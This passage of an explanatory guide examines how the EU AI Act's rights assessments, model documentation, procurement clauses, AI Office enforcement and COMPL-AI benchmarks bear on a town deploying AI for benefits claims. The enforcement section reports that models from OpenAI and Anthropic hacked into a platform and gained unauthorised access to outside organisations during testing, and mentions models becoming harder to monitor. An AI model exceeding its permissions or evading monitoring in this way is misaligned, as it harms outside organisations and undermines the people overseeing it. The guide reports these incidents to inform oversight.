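The town will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment as well, since ranking claims involves large-scale processing of sensitive personal data. Under the original Act, the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints that wording beside its July 2026 replacement. The European Parliament and Council now let the town refer to or copy the relevant sections of the data protection assessment where it already meets an obligation under Article 27.

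Cross-referencing saves officials from describing the same system twice, but the section they cite may be about something else. Even an excellent page on who can open the claim files does not meet the obligation to identify the risk that a family's claim ends up too low in the queue.

In some respects, the data protection assessment is more demanding than the fundamental rights assessment. Under the GDPR, the town must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and where appropriate it must seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. Article 27 contains none of these steps, so a town could complete all six elements without asking whether it needs to rank claims by machine.

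Combined forms already exist. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, describes the project once and then covers each assessment separately. Of its 64 pages, the data protection part takes up about forty and the fundamental rights part the last five. This is partly because the GDPR is much more detailed, and short forms have their merits, but an official who works through the document in order will be tired by the time they reach the rights questions. The European Data Protection Board published a draft template for data protection assessments in April 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation* (2026). Towns may therefore end up filling in two EU forms for the same system.

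### Notifying the authority

After the assessment, the town must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. Deployers may be exempt from this duty if the authority has allowed a system to be used early for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health (Article 46(1)).

Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply to the notification, and it sets no waiting period, so the town can begin ranking claims before anyone has read the form. Completed forms may go unread if oversight authorities lack resources, and FRA wants the EU and its member states to give them enough money, staff and technical support to oversee the use of AI effectively.

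Equality bodies can still request the form and other documents about the system. The public gets less, because Annex VIII only requires the town to enter a summary of the findings in the EU database when it registers its use of the system.

### The draft template of November 2026

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft template on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote it with input from FRA. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and guides deployers through the assessment with a series of questions. Once the Commission adopts the final version, deployers will have to use it for the assessment and send the completed template to the authority. The Commission also plans an online version on its AI Act information platform.

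The template comes with a draft explanatory notice, which explains which deployers need an assessment, when they must carry it out and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The last point matters most to a town that has bought a finished product, because much of what it can write about risk depends on what the provider has told it.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, and volunteers have until 4 December 2026 to apply. If too many apply, the office may choose among them so that the trial covers different uses, member states, and types and sizes of organisation. The trial should show which questions officials misunderstand. It could show more if someone independent compared the completed forms with how the systems perform, because a form that is easy to fill in can still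 miss the main harm.

The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which requires a deployer to describe its use of the system, the categories of people likely to be affected, the risks and the planned measures, but not to provide test results. The Commission presents the template's questions as a way to simplify compliance, and a demand for local trials would go well beyond the article. A town that has test results would still be wise to include them with the risks they concern.

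### Rating risks right by right

Some methods go further than the article by rating each risk. Several draw on work by Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method to researchers who apply for EU funding. The Commission's research department published this note in May 2026, with a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

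*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method has four levels of likelihood and four of severity. The assessor rates each affected right separately, without numeric scores, and does not average the results across rights.

The ban on averaging is the most useful part. Suppose the town finds a low risk to data protection, because access to the files is restricted, and a high risk of discrimination against claimants who write in a second language. A busy manager might accept the medium rating that an average would produce, but good data security does not help a family that loses its home because of how it writes. Separate ratings keep the high risk visible, and the town has to deal with it or explain why it has not.

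The note also contains two questionnaires, one for the researchers who run a project and one for the ethics experts who review it. Article 27 has no counterpart to the reviewers' questionnaire. The town assesses its own plan, and unless it arranges a review, the first outsider to read the assessment will be the authority that receives the notification, which may not have time to read it.

The Catalan Data Protection Authority, which supervises data protection in Catalonia's public sector, has turned a closely related method into free software. It published the first version on 7 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect and gives each right four ratings. The user then enters measures to reduce the risks, and the program recalculates the remaining risk. Mantelero led the working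 group that developed the underlying model, so the model's resemblance to the Commission's research note is not independent support for either.

The tables in DPD en xarxa's template combine probability and exposure, meaning how much of the group the harm could reach, into a likelihood rating. They combine the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it into a severity rating. Likelihood and severity then give the overall risk for the right being assessed. It makes sense to rate effort separately. The same misplaced claim could delay a payment by a week or lead to an eviction. The town can fix the late payment with a bank transfer, but a family that has lost its flat may take years to find another.

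The authority acknowledges that the program's "results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". The recalculated risk is the obvious weak point, because the program will understate it if the town overestimates how many misplaced claims its weekly check will catch. Ratings without numbers avoid false precision, but they cannot be compared with a limit such as 1 case in 200, since one official may call that rate low and another high.

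The authority tried the model on four real cases before presenting it to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Mantelero's university reported that the cases showed assessors could do without long checklists. This finding is encouraging, but it comes from the people who made the model, and four cases are few. The sensible course for the town is to rate its risks with a method of this kind and enter the results in the EU template, which it will have to submit anyway.

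### Paperwork, or a minimum to build on

The Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticised Article 27 well before the draft template appeared. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) calls the duty a step forward but warns that its scope is limited and its procedural safeguards are minimal. CECU wants affected people to take an active part in the assessments, and effective transparency so that others can oversee them.

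Recital 96 suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 does not oblige them to. It also does not require a town to abandon a system whose risks turn out to be serious. Article 99(4) sets an EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of Article 26 but omits Article 27, so any penalty for filing an empty assessment depends on national law.

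There is less evidence than argument about how organisations assess such risks. For its 2025 report, FRA interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in five countries, including Germany and Ireland. One of its main proposals was clear and consistent guidance on rights assessments, which suggests that organisations were unsure how to carry them out. Interviews are good for finding such confusion, but they cannot establish how often an assessment has changed a decision. No one can yet study that for Article 27, because the duty is still a year away. The prediction that the assessments will become paperwork is therefore plausible but untested.

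Some critics have tried to prevent that outcome by improving the process. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, urged the Commission to hold a public consultation on the template and to provide guidance, and the November package includes both. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* offers public authorities a five-phase process and a questionnaire. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes its purpose as meaningful governance rather than formal compliance. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* follows the suggestion in recital 96 and sets out a process in which affected people take part. A town can use any of these voluntarily while it waits for the final template.

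*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a paper in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that the assessment required by Article 27 is a minimum standard. The rules for providers, by contrast, harmonise the law fully so that AI products can circulate freely in the EU, and member states cannot add to them. On this reading, public authorities may examine a system more deeply than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use it, and the provider cannot challenge that decision under EU law.

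The paper compares such decisions to "selling arrangements", a term from EU case law on trade in goods. These are national rules about how shops sell goods, such as rules on opening hours, and they generally do not count as trade barriers if they affect domestic and imported goods alike.

This argument is convincing for a single town. No company has a right to sell it a ranking system, so the town can insist on a local trial before it buys. The argument is weaker for a national law that imposes much stricter assessments on every deployer. Recital 1 of the Act rules out national restrictions on the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. The legislators explicitly allowed stricter national rules in some areas, such as the protection of workers, but Article 27 has no such clause. A government could more safely write the stricter assessment into the rules for its own administration.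 Either way, permission to do more will not help much in a town that has neither the staff nor the inclination to do it.

Suppose, however, that the town fills in the template as carefully as in the table's good entries. The authority can then see that, before launch, the town identified families who struggle to write in German as a group at risk, assigned two clerks to look for misplaced claims and planned how to switch the ranking off. If such a family later loses its home, the town cannot say that nobody foresaw the risk. But the completed form would be the same whether the system misplaces one in ten of these families' claims or one in ten thousand. The town could learn the error rate only by testing the system on past claims.

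## What the model maker's documents show a public buyer

Before running its own trial, a town is likely to ask what the language model's maker already knows. Makers test heavily before a release, and some of what they learn would interest a benefits office. The AI Act requires them to share most of it with regulators and less with the software company that builds the assistant, but it hardly requires them to share anything with the town that buys it.

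### What the software company receives

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model maker to prepare information for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the rest of the amended Act, sets the minimum content, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training and testing data.

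Annex XII does not list test results. A software company may therefore learn that the model can take in several hundred pages at once, but not how often it misreports something on page 300. The company can argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing how it performed. This is a good argument, because Annex XII is only a minimum. The maker can answer that the results are confidential business information, which the same paragraph of the Act protects.

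A town that buys a finished assistant cannot make this argument, because the model maker owes the duty to companies that integrate the model, and the town does not integrate it. The legislators presumably expected the software company to pass on what its customers need, but the Act does not require it to tell them anything about accuracy if the assistant is not high-risk. A town that builds its own chatbot on the model becomes a provider and has the right to the Annex XII information.

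Complaint channels are divided in the same way. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for companies to report the maker of a model they build on. The town can use a general complaint tool, but it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as an assistant sold by the model's own maker.

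A maker that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, does not have to provide the information listed in Annex XII unless the model is among the most capable. A supplier that builds on such a model may therefore have very little documentation to show a public buyer, although it can test the model as much as it likes.

### What goes to the AI Office, and what the public sees

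| Document | Who gets it | Does it have to contain test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Not expressly |
| Safety reports on the most capable models (Code of Practice) | AI Office | Yes |
| Summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Everyone | No |
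| Instructions for use of a high-risk system (Article 13) | Deployers | Yes: accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups |

The Act calls the most capable models "models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. Makers of these models must add a detailed account of their evaluation methods and results to the technical documentation, and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

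Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which makers can use to demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a model documentation form, where the maker records the information that the Act requires it to keep for authorities and for companies that build on the model. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Their makers write a general framework for managing serious risks and send the AI Office a safety report on each model. According to the European Commission, most of the makers concerned have signed the code. Those that have not must show compliance another way.

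These papers deal with harm on a very large scale. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last is closest to the town's concerns, since a model that handled one ethnic group's claims badly in every benefits office in Europe might qualify, although one that confused two housing forms would not.

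Much of the Code is about organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers just one commitment, under which a maker must define who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work and who provides assurance. It is reassuring if a company has filled these roles, but a buyer can't tell from that how often the model fails.

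The summary of training content is the only document the Act requires a model maker to publish. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that makers list their main data collections in the summary. A town might learn from it roughly what kinds of text went into the model, but not what the model can do with a housing application.

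The rest of the model maker's documents are confidential. Makers send them to the AI Office through a platform called EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality, and Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets. So a town that asks the AI Office for the safety report on its supplier's model will probably be refused.

### What Article 13 adds for a high-risk system

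The town learns more if it buys a product made for ranking benefit claims. The provider's instructions for use must then state the system's tested accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, any known circumstances that could lower it, and the known risks of harm. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data the system needs and how well it performs for particular groups of people.

The words "when appropriate" are a problem for a benefits office because they let a provider decide that a breakdown of accuracy by group is unnecessary. Suppose a system correctly ranks 98 per cent of claims written in fluent German but only 80 per cent of those in halting German, which make up a tenth of all claims. Its overall accuracy is about 96 per cent. If the provider declares only this figure, the figure is true but hides the lower accuracy for the group most at risk. Leaving out the breakdown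 would be hard to defend for a product that affects people's livelihoods, but the town should ask for it before buying rather than argue about it afterwards.

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a metric, so one company may count a ranking as correct if an urgent claim lands in the top tenth, and another if it lands in the top half. The town cannot compare their accuracy percentages until it knows which rule each company used.

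Providers must upload the instructions for use when they register an Annex III system in the EU database, except in policing, migration and border control (Annex VIII). A town can therefore read the declared accuracy of several rival products before contacting any of the companies.

Article 13 does not apply to the town's letter-writing assistant or its ordinary chatbot, so for these the buyer has only what the companies choose to publish.

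### Reading a system card

Makers of leading models often release a new model with a system card, a report that describes how they tested it. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires them to publish one. Cards differ between companies, but the same kinds of test recur, and a town that wants to offer advice on benefits can sort them as follows.

| Test | Bearing on benefits advice | What the town still does not know |
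|---|---|---|
| False statements, using questions with known answers | High. A wrong answer can cost a resident money | Whether the assistant gets this year's local rules right |
| Bias, using questions about people who differ in, say, ethnicity or age | High | Whether it treats a badly written claim as a weak one |
| Languages, often using translated exam questions | High | How it copes with halting German full of spelling mistakes |
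| Hidden instructions in documents | High if residents can upload files | Whether the town's own set-up lets such a file do damage |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | None | – |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Low, unless the assistant can act in the town's systems | What access the town has given it |

The last two rows deserve the attention they get from makers and governments, but an official who reads many pages of good results from weapons tests may wrongly conclude that the model is safe in general. A model that refuses every request for help with a nerve agent could still tell a widow that she has missed a deadline that is a month away.

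Cyberattack tests matter most to a public buyer whose assistant can do more than draft text. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, describes two incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers on their own during security testing. Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. A town whose assistant can log in to the benefits register and change records should read what the maker has found about models that exceed their permissions, and should restrict the assistant's access regardless of those findings.

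Even the relevant rows of the model card may not show how well the town's product works, because the tests concern the model, often without the search function, standing instructions and filters that the software company adds. The product may do better than the model did in the tests because it can look up the rules, or worse because it looks up the wrong ones. The card may also describe a different version of the model from the one in the town's contract. If the supplier can't say which version it uses, the town can't use the card as evidence.

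### Getting more by contract

A buyer can ask for what the law does not give it. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offers a ready-made text. It is a working document for a network of public buyers, and the Commission states that it is not an official position. Several clauses would change what the town knows:

- The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. If the town requests it, the supplier must test in the town's own environment.
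- The technical documentation handed over at delivery must include test logs and dated, signed test reports. It must also give the accuracy for the specific groups on which the town will use the system.
- The town may have the system audited once a year, and again after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions.

The town normally pays for an audit, including a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but it owes no such fee if the audit shows that the supplier has broken its obligations.

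An annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The town has to fill it in, and it is probably the most valuable page in the document. For a tool that summarises claims, the town could enter the benefits office's limit for overlooked facts, which is 1 case in 200. If the town leaves the annex blank or writes "high accuracy", it will have paid for the right to test the tool without setting a level the tool must meet.

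The clauses also define intended purpose as the use that the public organisation intends. A contract cannot change the Act's definition, but under the Commission's draft guidelines it is evidence of the provider's purpose. A company that signed a contract to rank housing claims would struggle to argue later that it did not intend its product for that use.

The clauses work less well for products built on someone else's model. The section on data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets used in development, and a drafting note says that buyers must make other arrangements if only the public organisation holds them. With language models, it is more often the model maker that holds the training data, and the maker is not a party to the contract. The supplier can then pass on only what it received from the maker, which for the model itself may be little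 more than the information listed in Annex XII. The town does better to require tests of the finished product, which the supplier can run without the maker's help.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provides a lighter version, with a commentary, for systems that are not high-risk. It describes this version as customisable. Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, criticised an earlier version before the Act was final. He expected most public purchases of AI to fall under the light clauses, which leave each authority to choose which clauses to use and which standards to refer to. This criticism is still persuasive, because the authorities with the least expertise would have to make the most choices. A small town also has little leverage over a multinational that sells the same assistant to everyone on standard terms. It could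 gain some by buying jointly with other towns, or by making the local test a condition of the tender so companies know about it before they bid.

### The first four months of enforcement

Whether the town can rely on the AI Office to check the maker's claims depends on how the office uses the powers it has had since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it still prefers to begin with technical talks and will use these powers where talks are not enough.

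The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers received a "Simple request for information" that was more complex than its title suggested. Makers of models with systemic risk, he writes, also received questions about their duties under Article 55. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation.

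After the summer's hacking incidents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One possible reason for doubt is Article 2(8), which excludes testing before a model reaches the market.

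According to a news report that Uuk summarises, by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month.

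This is a quick start for a new regulator, but it does little to help a benefits office. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its maker complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. It is not tasked with checking whether the model gives sound advice on housing support. Its capacity is also limited. Before these powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

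In an open letter to EU leaders in November, also in Uuk's newsletter, three policy organisations and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what makers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Until the EU can do this, a town that quotes a maker's figure is usually relying on the maker's word.

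If the Commission restricted or recalled the model behind the assistant, the software company would have to switch to another, perhaps within days, and the town would have to repeat its tests. The town should know in advance how the office would manage without the assistant in the meantime.

### How far to rely on the maker

A town official could fairly object that all this is the maker's job. The maker knows the model better than anyone, employs specialists and can test it on more questions in an afternoon than a benefits office could mark in a year. Only testing on that scale is likely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Thousands of towns would also waste effort repeating the same tests, and most would do them badly.

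A town can rely on the model maker's results for some purposes. It should not test for itself whether a model helps people build weapons, and it does not need to repeat tests of whether one model invents facts more often than another. The maker's results are good enough to rule out weak candidates, provided that the town allows for the maker's interest in looking good.

The maker has not seen the town's prompts, documents or users, and more testing on other people's questions does not make up for that. Suppose the maker correctly reports that its model misstates a document it has been given in 1 answer out of 100. The town's search function retrieves last year's housing rules in another 4 cases out of 100, and the assistant accurately repeats them. Residents then get wrong advice about 5 times in 100. The maker could run another million tests without finding 4 of those 5 errors, because they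 come from outdated rules in the town's own files.

Users matter as much, because they may leave out information that a maker's test question would usually include. A resident may not mention that her son has moved back in, because she doesn't know that it affects her claim. An experienced clerk would ask about this. Whether the assistant asks depends on the model, the standing instructions and how she phrases her question. The town can change the first two before launch, but not the third. It can collect real questions from its counter and telephone line, remove the names and test the assistant on them.

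The maker's documents can reduce the work that trial takes. If a system card reports that accuracy falls in Romanian, and many of the town's claimants write in it, the office knows to take its largest sample from their claims.

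## A benchmark suite built for the AI Act, and the limits of benchmarks

Buyers can't easily compare models by their makers' own test results, because each company chooses its tests and decides how to report them. Public benchmarks let anyone compare several models on the same questions. Hundreds exist, on subjects from school mathematics to racial prejudice, but few relate to the law. To fill this gap, ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI developed COMPL-AI, a free collection of benchmarks arranged around the AI Act. INSAIT (2024) presented it on 16 October 2024 as the first framework for evaluating generative AI under the Act.

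### From legal principle to score

Recital 27 of the Act restates a set of ethical principles for trustworthy AI. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, started from six of them: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. They collected the Act's duties under each principle, rewrote them as eighteen technical requirements for a language model, and looked for benchmarks to measure each one.

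Twelve of the eighteen requirements have tests. The other six include explainability, which nobody can yet measure reliably in language models, and environmental impact, which the maker reports on a form. Human oversight has no technical requirement because it concerns how people deploy a system. The suite therefore leaves out much of what Article 26 requires of a town.

Every test gives a score between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The table follows one principle down to its scores.

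| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency: people should know when they are communicating with an AI system |
| Duty in the Act | Article 50(1): the provider must design the system so that people learn this |
| Technical requirement | Disclosure of AI presence |
| Benchmark | 74 yes/no questions, some of them misleading, to which the model must reply that it is not human |
| Score | Share of correct replies: 1.00 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.59 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.36 for Yi-34B |

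Anyone can reproduce this score, but it covers only part of the duty. The provider must normally make sure that residents know they are talking to an AI without having to ask, and the benchmark tests only how the model answers when someone does ask. A chatbot with a prominent notice can therefore comply even if its model handles trick questions badly, and a perfect score does not mean that residents who never ask will be told. ChatGPT also generated the questions, including "Can you verify your human status?", which few people would type into a public-service chatbot.

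Averaging hides more information. COMPL-AI averages the tests within each requirement, the requirements within each principle, and then the principles. Yi-34B answered only about 27 of the 74 questions correctly, yet its overall score was 0.75, the same as Llama 2-70B, which got 89 per cent of them right. Answering all 74 correctly would have raised Yi-34B's overall score only to 0.78. Mantelero's method for rating fundamental rights does not allow averaging across rights, and a buyer would do well to apply the same rule to COMPL-AI's scores.

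### The first results, and the suite now

The first results are out of date, since all twelve models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and two small models tied for the lowest, 0.72. The differences were much larger on some individual requirements. On tests with hostile instructions designed to make a model break its rules, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.80 and Mistral-7B 0.27.

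All twelve models did poorly on fairness, where the best score was 0.63. COMPL-AI measures fairness with two tests. In one, the model guesses from a list of personal details whether someone earns more than a certain amount, and it loses points for treating men and women differently. The other compares the films the model recommends to a user before and after it is given a detail such as the user's religion or country.

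Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on the income test and 0.02 on the film test, which gave it an unremarkable average of 0.51. The income score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that guessed everyone was poor would get full marks. Neither test resembles a claim for housing support, especially one made in halting German.

The results for four of the twelve requirements were useless for comparing models. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not test its suitability. Every model scored 0 on watermarking because none offered a watermark they could test. Every model scored 1 on privacy and at least 0.98 on copyright because the tests looked for particular e-mail addresses and books that the model might never have seen. The researchers call these near-perfect scores largely uninformative. Even so, these two tests made up the whole privacy principle, so every model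 received almost full marks for a fifth of its overall score.

The developers are rebuilding the suite, according to *COMPL-AI*, the project's public code repository from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. They are replacing tests that have become too easy or whose questions may have leaked, and adding support for the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Scores from the old and new versions are not reliably comparable, even for a test with the same name, because the new version runs some tests differently.

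The current list contains 27 tests. It still includes the questions about being human and the income and film tests, but no test covers privacy, copyright, watermarks or training data. Dropping the uninformative tests is an improvement, although a buyer who wants evidence on those subjects must now look elsewhere.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A fairness score is useful only to the extent that the test's questions measure fairness. Researchers call this extent construct validity. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe a quality such as personality directly and need a good substitute to measure.

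Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this link in *Measuring what Matters*. Their 29 expert reviewers read papers on 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten rested on a definition that the field broadly accepts. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

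Two reviewers agreed only moderately when they assessed the same paper, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall findings. A town that buys an AI system based on its safety score should still be concerned, because researchers define "harmlessness", among other terms, in conflicting ways.

TruthfulQA shows how loosely a benchmark can be tied to the property it is said to measure. Its questions tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. COMPL-AI first counted it as a test of capability and now lists it under "societal alignment". *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas built around COMPL-AI's requirements, in which TruthfulQA counts towards both capability and toxicity. The questions are the same in each case, so at least some of these labels must overstate what the test measures.

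Criticism has also come from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they do not speak for the Commission. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. Because they selected studies for their criticism, the review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

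One of their examples is a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20 per cent. A system that ranks benefit claims could go wrong in the same way. If most urgent claims in the test set arrived with a social worker's letter, the system could score well by looking for the letter, and a family without a social worker would end up at the bottom of the list.

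Eriksson and colleagues also report that scores on many well-known safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. A company can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". A classic check on a test is whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait and differ from those of tests of other traits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. A town cannot do such work itself, but before relying on a score it can read ten of the questions to see whether they concern its own use, such as housing support, or something unrelated, such as film recommendations.

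### Gaps in subject, language and law

Even valid tests may leave out important risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the risks listed in the Code of Practice. There were too many questions to sort by hand, so they used a language model and checked its judgements against a sample of 597 questions that people had labelled.

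On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. About 7 per cent covered everything else on the list, including discrimination. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The zeros come partly from the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues selected six public question sets, most of them general exams, while developers of leading models use other methods to test for dangerous abilities. The study still shows that a high average on popular benchmarks cannot replace a full risk assessment.

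A benefits office most fears false statements from a chatbot. The suite emphasizes invented facts, but its questions about them mainly cover general knowledge, so a model can answer them correctly and still invent a deadline for housing support.

Language is a larger gap for most European towns. The EU has 24 official languages, and Eriksson and colleagues found that safety evaluations dealt almost exclusively with English. COMPL-AI's closest test to a badly written claim altered 500 exam questions in ten ways, including typing errors, misspellings and changes of dialect. All eleven models tested kept at least 94 per cent of their original accuracy.

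That result is mildly encouraging, since spelling mistakes alone did little harm. But a claimant who is still learning German may use the wrong word for a tenancy or leave out a verb, and the reader has to work out what she meant. A multiple-choice exam is easier in this respect because the right answer is among the options. The rebuilt suite includes INCLUDE, an exam in many languages, which tests knowledge but not safety.

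*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, are not enough to show when people can rely on legal AI, partly because the correct answer often depends on the jurisdiction. Translating the tasks does not solve this problem. A model may answer a question about housing benefit correctly for one country and wrongly for the next. Towns can also have their own rules, so only someone who knows the rules in force in the town can write the answer key.

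### Leaked questions and selected scores

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions are on the internet, where companies collect training data. A model that has seen the questions and answers can repeat the answers without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, even though the site rated them as equally easy. By far the most plausible explanation is that the model had memorized the older problems. A later study found that the developers of only 9 out of 30 models reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

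The remedy is to test the model on questions it cannot have seen. A benefits office is unusually well placed to do this because its old case files have never been public. It should also keep its test cases from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to them, even without meaning to cheat.

Companies can also mislead buyers with genuine scores by choosing which ones to publish. Prandi and colleagues looked at the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five had used MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but only two had used BBQ, which tests for prejudice. A missing score is a good reason to ask the supplier about it, though it does not prove a bad result.

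Choosing the best of several attempts is harder to detect. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score by about 3 points in either direction. The highest score will on average be 4 to 5 points above the versions' true level. If the company publishes only that score, the buyer sees an improvement that does not exist. Outsiders can rarely check a published score, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the result. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which only four of 24 leading benchmarks came with the scripts needed to repeat the published results.

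Gaps in the data can distort a comparison even when no one is hiding results. In COMPL-AI's first results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 on robustness and Claude 3 Opus 0.81, but GPT-4 Turbo took all five robustness tests, while Claude 3 Opus has results for only two. On those two tests, their averages are about 0.83 and 0.82. Guldimann and colleagues mark incomplete scores with a symbol, which is easy to lose when someone copies the numbers into a tender report.

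### Scores without error bars

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so every score carries some uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

This matters most when a test is short. In the disclosure test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.97 and Llama 2-7B scored 0.93, a difference of three replies out of 74, which chance could easily produce. The gap between 1.00 and 0.36 is far too large for chance to explain.

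Quériaux and colleagues recall a meeting at BNP Paribas where a reviewer asked what a disclosure score of 0.50 was based on. An engineer had to search a 209-line log to find out that it was based on ten replies. If five of the ten were correct, the model's true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 81 per cent. A town should therefore ask for the number of questions behind any score and the results of repeated runs, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. If a supplier reports a score to two decimal places but can provide neither, the second decimal place is not meaningful.

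### Why a model's score does not describe the town's assistant

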